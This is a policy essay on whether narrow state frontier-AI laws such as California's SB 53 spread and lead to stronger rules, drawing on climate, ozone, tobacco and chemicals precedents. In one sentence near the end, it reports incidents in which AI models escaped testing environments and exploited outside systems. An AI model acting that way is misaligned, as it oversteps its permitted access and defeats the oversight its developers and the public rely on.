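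The states that have enacted frontier laws are Democratic, but the idea has some support in both parties. LegiScan lists only Democratic sponsors for the California law (*CA SB53*) but classes the Illinois bill (*IL SB0315*) as broadly bipartisan. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, found that early state AI policy often had support from both parties. They surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022.

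They argue that cooperation was easier then because neither party had a settled position on AI and legislators could present it as a question for neutral experts. It became harder as lobbying grew more organised and debates moved to stronger regulation. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted answered the survey, so the case studies are better evidence. These suggest that a light law may win support from both parties more easily than a demanding one, however many companies it covers.

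Rules on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, have spread much faster than frontier AI laws. Tech Policy Press's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that California and New York enacted companion chatbot laws in 2025. Six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control followed with the same or similar laws in 2026.

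Chatbot laws usually cover more companies than SB 53 does, so covering few companies cannot explain their success. They address one familiar kind of product and often harm to children, which makes them popular and easy to understand. This fits Boushey's account well. It is less clear how many of the 14 states were copying others, since all of them had the same reports of harm to respond to.

### Copies of Colorado's law

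Colorado's 2024 law inspired many bills. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) put 11.7% of the 2025 state bills it counted in the category for automated decisions and high-risk systems, and 2.9% in the category for frontier models. Not every bill in the larger category followed Colorado, but the broad approach clearly drew interest and ran into difficulty only later.

| State | What happened to the broad model | What the state enacted |
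|---|---|---|
| Colorado | The legislature replaced its own law in May 2026 | Notices, explanations and human review |
| Connecticut | Bills passed the Senate in two sessions but stalled after the governor threatened a veto | A 2026 law on several separate AI subjects |
| Virginia | The governor vetoed a bill in 2025 | A 2026 law that does not regulate high-risk systems directly |
| Texas | Legislators replaced an early draft with duties on high-risk systems | A 2025 law that mainly bans specific harmful uses |
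| New York | The Senate passed a bill with independent audits and sent it to the Assembly in June 2026 | No Colorado-style law by mid-2026 |

Connecticut had tried to move together with Colorado, and its retreat shows how a model law can break into parts. Engine calls the state's 2026 law, SB 5, a narrowed bill because it dropped the general duties on developers and users of AI. But SB 5 is still broad in the subjects it covers, which according to LexBlog include frontier models, chatbots, employment and the labelling of AI content.

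Connecticut's SB 5 also borrows part of California's law. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), its whistleblower protections follow California's template and use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. A count of states with frontier laws could leave Connecticut out because it did not adopt California's full set of duties. Including it would raise the count from three to four, making narrow rules appear a third more widespread.

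In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione sponsored both the early draft and the law that passed. He told Bloomberg Government that Texas had found it most effective to regulate what people absolutely do not want AI to do, instead of what it could do in theory. This is an argument for covering fewer harms, but the law still bundles several policies, including notices from state agencies and limits on collecting biometric data such as fingerprints.

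The timing shows that other states had their own reasons to oppose Colorado's model, though they may also have learned from its troubles. Connecticut's governor first threatened a veto in 2024, and both that threat and Virginia's veto came before Colorado's first delay. The same business objections probably stopped the model in several places at once. Colorado's later retreat gave opponents elsewhere an example to cite.

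States can also adopt similar rules without copying each other. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) groups Colorado's new law with California's rules on automated decisions, which cover many of the same fields. California's privacy agency issued those rules under a privacy law that predates Colorado's AI law. A count of states that regulate automated decisions would include both, though neither state simply copied the other.

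Narrow rules like California's SB 53 are ahead of broad ones like Colorado's in enacted laws, but the broad model is ahead in bills, which shows at least that it is popular with sponsors. The comparison does not isolate the effect of breadth, because Colorado's original law also imposed heavier duties than SB 53 does. No state has tested a broad law with light duties for long enough to show whether others will copy it. Colorado's 2026 replacement could provide that test after it starts in January.

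### Imitations of the EU AI Act

Outside Europe, South Korea has gone furthest with a general AI law comparable to the EU's. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and sets special duties for "high-impact" systems, which resemble the EU's high-risk systems and are used in fields such as health care, energy and hiring. But the Korean law bans no uses outright, and its largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Under the EU act, a company that uses AI in a banned way can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

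South Korea adopted a law with coverage similar to the EU's but far lighter penalties. Its legislators had been working on AI bills before the EU finished its act, so part of the similarity may have arisen independently. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed a bill that sorts AI by risk, but it still needed the lower house's approval. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI development and contains no penalties. Canada proposed a more comprehensive bill, but it never passed.

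American states have moved away from the European pattern. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found that bills covering AI across the whole economy, already somewhat rare in 2025, were even rarer in 2026. Most of the remaining bills took a light approach, for example by clarifying who is liable when AI causes harm. Legislators had turned to separate bills on chatbots, health care, pricing and other subjects.

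Even for frontier models, the states did not copy the EU's definitions. They took their computing threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which CSIS says became a reference point for the EU's negotiators too. The EU act has a lower threshold, and its code of practice for frontier developers also covers risks to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out.

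CSIS concludes that California's rules resemble the EU's probably because the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups took part in both debates, not because Europe exported its rules. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead work on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and the California report that shaped SB 53. This overlap is a persuasive explanation for the shared ideas, but it does not explain why some sentences appear word for word in three state laws.

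CSIS also found that the measures common to most of these rules already appeared in companies' own policies. States may have copied SB 53 readily because it required developers to change little of what they already did. If so, its spread is stronger evidence that light, familiar duties are readily adopted than that the law has changed what developers do.

### When companies comply beyond the border

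A rule can have effects abroad even if no other government copies it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls Europe's version of this the Brussels effect. A company that sells in Europe may follow the EU's rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. For example, after the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple put that port on the iPhones it sold worldwide.

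The AI Act's duties on training and testing a model are more likely to affect people outside Europe than its duties on how an employer uses one. An employer that uses software to rank applicants could assess it for bias and offer human review in Paris but not in Dallas. A developer would find it much more expensive to train separate models for Europe and America.

This supports rules on frontier models, which are narrow in the sense that their duties fall on few companies. But the advantage comes from how hard it is to make different versions of the product for different places. A law that covered thousands of phone makers would have the same advantage if each had to choose one design for the whole world.

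Companies can also avoid a foreign rule by keeping a product out of places where the rule applies. In 2024 Meta withheld a new AI model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation there. The dispute was mainly about data protection. Withdrawing from a large market is expensive, but companies can still do it.

There is little direct evidence yet that the AI Act has changed how companies behave outside Europe. Its main duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect. Developers publish safety frameworks worldwide, but several did so before any law required it, and 20 companies had made voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It would be stronger evidence if developers applied a costly European requirement worldwide that they had not already chosen to adopt.

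Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three U.S. frontier AI laws have created "a de facto national compliance standard". This is largely right for published documents, because people in Ohio can also read a safety framework that a developer posts online to comply with California law.

The other duties do less for people outside the states that impose them. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Officials may share the reports with other governments, but a state such as Ohio has no right to receive them. People in other states can read the information that developers publish, but their own officials cannot enforce the rules behind it. Ohio's attorney general, for example, cannot fine a developer under California's law for breaking its framework.

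When other states copy a rule, it also gains some protection that it doesn't get when companies follow one state's rule across borders. If California alone required safety frameworks, its legislature could end the requirement by itself. If three states require them, and each independently has a 10% chance of repealing its law within ten years, the chance that all three do so is one in a thousand. In practice the risks aren't independent, because Congress could override all three laws at once.

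## Whether narrow rules lead to broader ones

Many supporters of the three frontier AI laws want stronger duties later, even if all three laws last. The case for starting narrow depends partly on how a first law affects the chances of passing a stronger one. The first law may give officials and allies what they need to pass the stronger law, or it may satisfy the public and leave the stronger law with too little support.

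### The case for starting small

People who defend a modest first law can accept that it is not enough and argue that a stronger one cannot pass yet, because officials lack expertise, nobody has good data on the risks, and the companies that would pay are better organised than the people who would benefit. A modest law could change all three conditions. An agency that receives incident reports has to hire people who understand them, the reports may show which dangers are most pressing, and firms that sell safety services may lobby for more demanding rules.

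Climate researchers have developed this argument in detail. Many economists recommend a price on carbon emissions, but a price gives polluters an immediate reason to oppose it. In 2015 Jonas Meckling and three colleagues argued in the journal Science that governments should begin with benefits, such as subsidies and tax rebates for clean energy. CITRIS's *How to beat the climate crisis?*, a University of California press release, explains their reasoning that the coalition for stricter climate policy grows as green industries grow.

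In *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues developed a general model of how one policy can prepare the way for another. Their longer discussion paper, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), distinguishes "ratcheting up", which makes a policy stricter, from "ratcheting out", which extends it to more sectors, issues or places. It also identifies four barriers that an early policy can lower. The AI examples in the last column are inferences.

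| Barrier | Early step in climate policy | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Support solar power until it becomes cheap | Fund research that makes safety testing cheaper |
| Strong opponents and weak supporters | Build up renewable energy companies and exempt some heavy industry | Create a market for auditors |
| Inexperienced institutions | Let an agency build skills on a related task | Have an agency collect incident reports |
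| Free riding, where other governments benefit without acting | Agree on a treaty or link carbon markets | Get several states to adopt the same duties |

Germany is one of their two main examples. In 2000, German solar power needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour. A law guaranteed producers a fixed price, which attracted manufacturers and investors from outside the old utilities, and costs fell. Germany later raised its target for renewable electricity from 20% by 2020 to at least 80% by 2050. In their other example, California, clean energy businesses helped defeat a 2010 ballot measure that would have effectively repealed the state's greenhouse gas rules.

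Pahle and colleagues say that to support such a story, a researcher has to identify the barrier, show how the first policy lowered it, and show that the stronger policy followed as a result. They admit that this is very hard. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world’s largest emitters*, studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters rather than hand-picked cases, and found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading towards carbon pricing. But the order of the policies doesn't prove that the earlier ones led to the later ones. A government that was slowly becoming more worried about the climate would probably pass the easy policies first, even if they did nothing to help the hard ones.

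A bigger problem in applying this research to AI is that the early climate policies paid people, whereas California's SB 53 mostly requires developers to write documents. Meckling's argument supports starting with a policy people will want to keep, which is different from starting with a weak version of the final restriction. Leicht proposed a closer equivalent for AI in 2024, arguing that governments should have built up their AI safety institutes before attempting binding rules. The institutes could gain expertise and credibility while provoking little opposition, and legislators would take their advice seriously once the risks became more concrete.

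### How a first step can block the second

Legislators who have passed a modest law can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem. The law may also bar other governments from passing stricter rules. Even if it doesn't, companies that have adjusted to it can argue that officials should see how it works before adding anything. Shipan and Volden's research on smoking suggests that a limited law can reduce the pressure for a broader one, since local bans sometimes made a statewide ban less likely.

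Supporters of a narrow rule can also become an obstacle to a broader one. Pahle and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy companies opposed replacing their subsidies with a stricter carbon price. The subsidies had created a lobby for subsidies rather than for the cheapest way to cut emissions. Similarly, an audit firm paid to check whether AI developers follow their own safety frameworks might resist a government standard that required different skills.

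### The Montreal and Kyoto protocols

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best example of a narrow rule that grew. Governments signed it to protect the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. It first covered eight chemicals: five CFCs, used in products such as refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Richer countries had to halve their use of the CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out these chemicals and added others, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for CFCs forward to 1996. The treaty now covers nearly 100 substances, and every member of the United Nations has joined.

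The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was much broader from the start. It covered carbon dioxide and five other greenhouse gases or groups of gases, which come from almost every part of an economy. Only industrialised countries had targets. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, and Japan and Russia refused new targets for the years after 2012.

The two treaties dealt with very different problems. In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates of their costs and benefits for the United States. The Montreal Protocol was expected to cost about $21 billion and bring almost $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer. The Kyoto Protocol was expected to cost $325 billion and bring only $12 billion in benefits.

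Cheap substitutes explain part of this difference, but the gap in benefits explains more. By these estimates, the Montreal Protocol would have been well worth it for the United States even if it had cost as much as Kyoto. Kyoto's costs would have exceeded its benefits even if they had been as low as Montreal's. Both estimates are old, and Kyoto's probably understates the damage from climate change. Still, they suggest that a climate treaty limited to a few sources of carbon dioxide would also have struggled in the Senate.

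Substitutes mattered more to the companies. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, indicated in 1986 that it could produce alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them. The 1987 limits helped create that market, and DuPont could then profit from selling the replacements. Coal companies had no similar product to sell. This fits the sequencing theory, because the first rule lowered a barrier to the next one. But scientists also reported new ozone losses in March 1988, just before DuPont promised to stop making CFCs, so the treaty was not the only reason industry resistance weakened.

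The procedures also made the treaty easier to strengthen. By a two-thirds vote, its members can tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers, and the change binds all of them without new ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country has to ratify. From the early 1990s, a fund helped poorer members pay for the transition.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) provide a more direct comparison because both treaties have covered them. HFCs, which replaced many CFCs, don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Kyoto included them from the start, but a country could meet its overall target by cutting other gases. In 2016 the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to cut HFCs by more than 80% over about thirty years. The United States ratified that amendment in 2022, though it had never ratified Kyoto. By then, companies had alternatives to HFCs that they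 wanted to sell.

HFCs also show a drawback of starting narrow. Governments had regulated chemicals because of one harm, ozone loss, and companies switched to substitutes that caused another. Kyoto was still useful despite its breadth. Pahle and colleagues argue that it was essential to the launch of the EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005 and is still running.

### The cigarette label law and the chemicals law

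The first American law on cigarette labels is an example of a weak rule that blocked stronger ones. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule requiring strong health warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements. Before the rule took effect, Congress replaced it with the 1965 label law, which required only a mild caution on packets. The law also barred states and agencies from requiring a different health warning on packets, and from requiring any health warning in advertisements until July 1969.

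Congress went further in a law that President Nixon signed in 1970, which banned cigarette advertising on radio and television and strengthened the warning on packets. The expiry date in the earlier law probably helped. As that date, in July 1969, approached, federal regulators proposed new limits on advertising, so the tobacco companies could no longer rely on the old law and Congress had to return to the subject.

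But the 1970 law also extended the ceiling by barring states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. That ban had no expiry date, and Congress did not relax it until 2009, and then only in part. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban also blocked some claims by smokers that companies had not warned them adequately. This example suggests, though it can't establish, that people who accept a ceiling in return for a modest law should insist that the ceiling expires. The ceiling in the June 2026 House draft on AI would have expired after three years.

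The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 shows that a law can start broad and still be hard to use. It covered most industrial chemicals and let the EPA restrict any that posed an unreasonable risk. However, about 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market unless the agency proved they posed such a risk, and the agency had to choose the least burdensome remedy that would work. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on almost all asbestos products, which it issued in 1989. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate.

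The EPA did not use this power to ban another existing chemical before Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The new version removed the least-burdensome test and required the agency to review existing chemicals. The House passed it 403 to 12. By then states were restricting chemicals themselves, and manufacturers wanted uniform national rules. The compromise gave them wider preemption of state law. In 2024, 33 years after losing in court, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos companies still imported.

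The 1976 act had broad coverage but gave the agency powers that were hard to use. It remained in place for forty years, although for most of that time it did little about chemicals already on the market. Pressure to improve it came partly from narrower state laws. This fits another idea from Pahle and colleagues, that a patchwork of local rules can lead a higher government to act because companies want one standard.

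### Banning tobacco sales to a generation

In December 2022 New Zealand passed a law that would have permanently banned shops from selling tobacco to anyone born in 2009 or later. The law would also have cut the number of shops selling tobacco from about 6,000 to 600, and made manufacturers remove most of the nicotine from cigarettes. A new government repealed all three measures in February 2024, before any of them took effect.

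Britain chose the same birth year. Its Tobacco and Vapes Act received royal assent in April 2026 (Partridge, 2026, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*, Association of Directors of Public Health). The ban on selling tobacco to people born on or after 1 January 2009 starts on 1 January 2027 (NHS, *What is the new law on tobacco*), so it had not begun in early December 2026, although the law was in force.

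Britain's law covers more products than New Zealand's. In October 2026 the government used it to extend the ban on sales to under-18s to all vapes and nicotine products, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* (2026). But New Zealand's law would have imposed heavier burdens on shops, manufacturers and existing smokers, while Britain's generational ban lets anyone who can already buy tobacco legally keep buying it. This fits the evidence from Colorado and the EU that heavy duties endanger a rule more than wide coverage does.

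Party politics and timing are at least equally plausible explanations. In Britain, a Conservative government first proposed the ban and a Labour government passed it. In New Zealand, one of the parties in the new coalition had campaigned for repeal. New Zealand's generational ban was not due to start until 2027, four years after it passed and with an election in between. Britain left only eight months between passing its ban and starting it, and its next general election is not due until 2029.

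Both countries had already banned smoking in indoor workplaces, restricted tobacco displays in shops and required plain packaging, so these earlier steps don't explain why the two laws had different outcomes. The steps may have made a generational ban thinkable, but they didn't prevent the repeal of New Zealand's.

A generational ban also widens without another vote, because the minimum legal age rises by a year every year. Legislators could write later steps into a first AI law in the same way. But opponents may cancel those steps before they take effect, as happened in New Zealand.

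### Whether frontier AI laws have begun to widen

In 2026 politicians in Illinois and California tried to strengthen frontier AI rules, with varying results.

| Measure | What it adds | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly outside audits | Law, with audits from January 2028 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Official recognition and registration of AI auditors | Signed in September, with the registry due by January 2029 |
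| Governor Newsom's recommendations | State safety standards, compulsory independent testing, emergency shutdown orders, limits on AI that designs its own successor | Published in November, not law |
| California's ASSURE Act (AB 1) | Outside safety auditors, more companies covered, rules on model development | Introduced on 7 December |

The Illinois audit requirement is the clearest evidence so far that a light frontier AI law can lead to a more demanding one. Duball and White report in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Companies that already publish safety frameworks under SB 53 may find an audit of those frameworks a fairly small addition.

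But audit requirements predate SB 53. California's SB 1047 and New York's original law had both included them, and the two states removed them to get a law their governors would accept. Over the whole period, frontier bills went from heavy duties to light ones and then part of the way back. The Illinois law also doesn't show whether a legislature will widen its own earlier law, as supporters of SB 53 are counting on California's to do.

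Illinois tried to protect its stricter audit rule. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, all three states let developers comply through an equivalent federal standard that the state accepts, but Illinois will accept one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own. This could encourage Congress to include audits, although Congress could still preempt the Illinois law without them. Illinois and California have also preempted local rules, on a smaller scale, by barring cities from regulating frontier models.

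California's two audit laws come closer to what the climate researchers recommend. They recognise and regulate auditors without adding an audit requirement to SB 53, so they could help an auditing industry form before most developers have to hire auditors. The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own system before national and international standards were ready.

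Newsom's recommendations are a larger change. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a shutdown capability. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes both in some form, along with a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. The announcement follows dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

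Those incidents probably did more than SB 53 to change the politics. The law may have helped, since the officials who wrote the recommendations consulted the emergency agency that receives incident reports under it. But nobody has yet shown, by the test that Pahle and colleagues set, that SB 53 caused the proposal for a second law. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so another governor will decide whether to sign any bill based on his recommendations.

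The ASSURE Act would be a more direct test. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it with the support of two AI safety groups (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). It would extend California's rules to more companies and to how they develop models (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). If it passes with the support of auditors or of developers that already comply with SB 53, that would be good evidence for starting with narrow rules.

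Some evidence also supports the ceiling objection. New York's governor used California's SB 53 as the model for weakening a stronger bill that her legislature had passed. Without SB 53, she might have vetoed the bill or signed something tougher, so it is unclear whether SB 53 weakened New York's law or made it possible. In Congress, the June draft would have adopted duties much like SB 53's and barred states from going further on model development.

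Governors have also cited existing rules when vetoing AI bills that were not about frontier AI. Virginia's Glenn Youngkin pointed to existing laws on discrimination and privacy when he vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in 2025. The same year, Newsom vetoed a bill on automated decisions at work and wrote that California should first see how well its new privacy rules dealt with the problem. Both governors also had other objections, so the existing rules may have been more a convenient argument than the deciding one.

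### Whether step-by-step regulation is fast enough

The members of the Montreal Protocol strengthened it within three years, while Congress took forty years to fix the chemicals law. Even three years could be too long for AI. SB 53 became law in September 2025, and the first audits under Illinois's law are not due until 2028, at least 27 months later. If developers released a much more capable model every six months, four would appear in that time.

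To illustrate this objection, suppose a strong law has a 10% chance of passing each year on its own, and passing a modest law first raises that chance to 15%. The chance of getting the strong law within ten years rises from about 65% to 80%, but the chance within two years rises only from 19% to 28%. If the worst dangers are two years away, a strong law will probably not pass in time, even if a modest law makes it more likely.

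But holding out for the strong law would do even worse on these numbers, and would leave no law in the meantime. Speed is a reason to reject a modest law only if that law makes a stronger one less likely. This could happen if a serious incident gave legislators a brief chance to pass a demanding law and they decided the existing one was enough. Leicht similarly concedes that building institutions first assumes the risks will grow fairly smoothly, and that the case for it is weaker if AI suddenly becomes dangerous.

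Legislators can also make a rule easier to strengthen by letting officials do it without a new law, much as the Montreal Protocol's members can tighten limits without ratification. New York's new AI office can already write further rules, and Newsom's proposed emergency shutdown orders would let California's officials act within days. But officials who can strengthen a rule on their own can often weaken it the same way, as the EPA did when it rescinded its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public.
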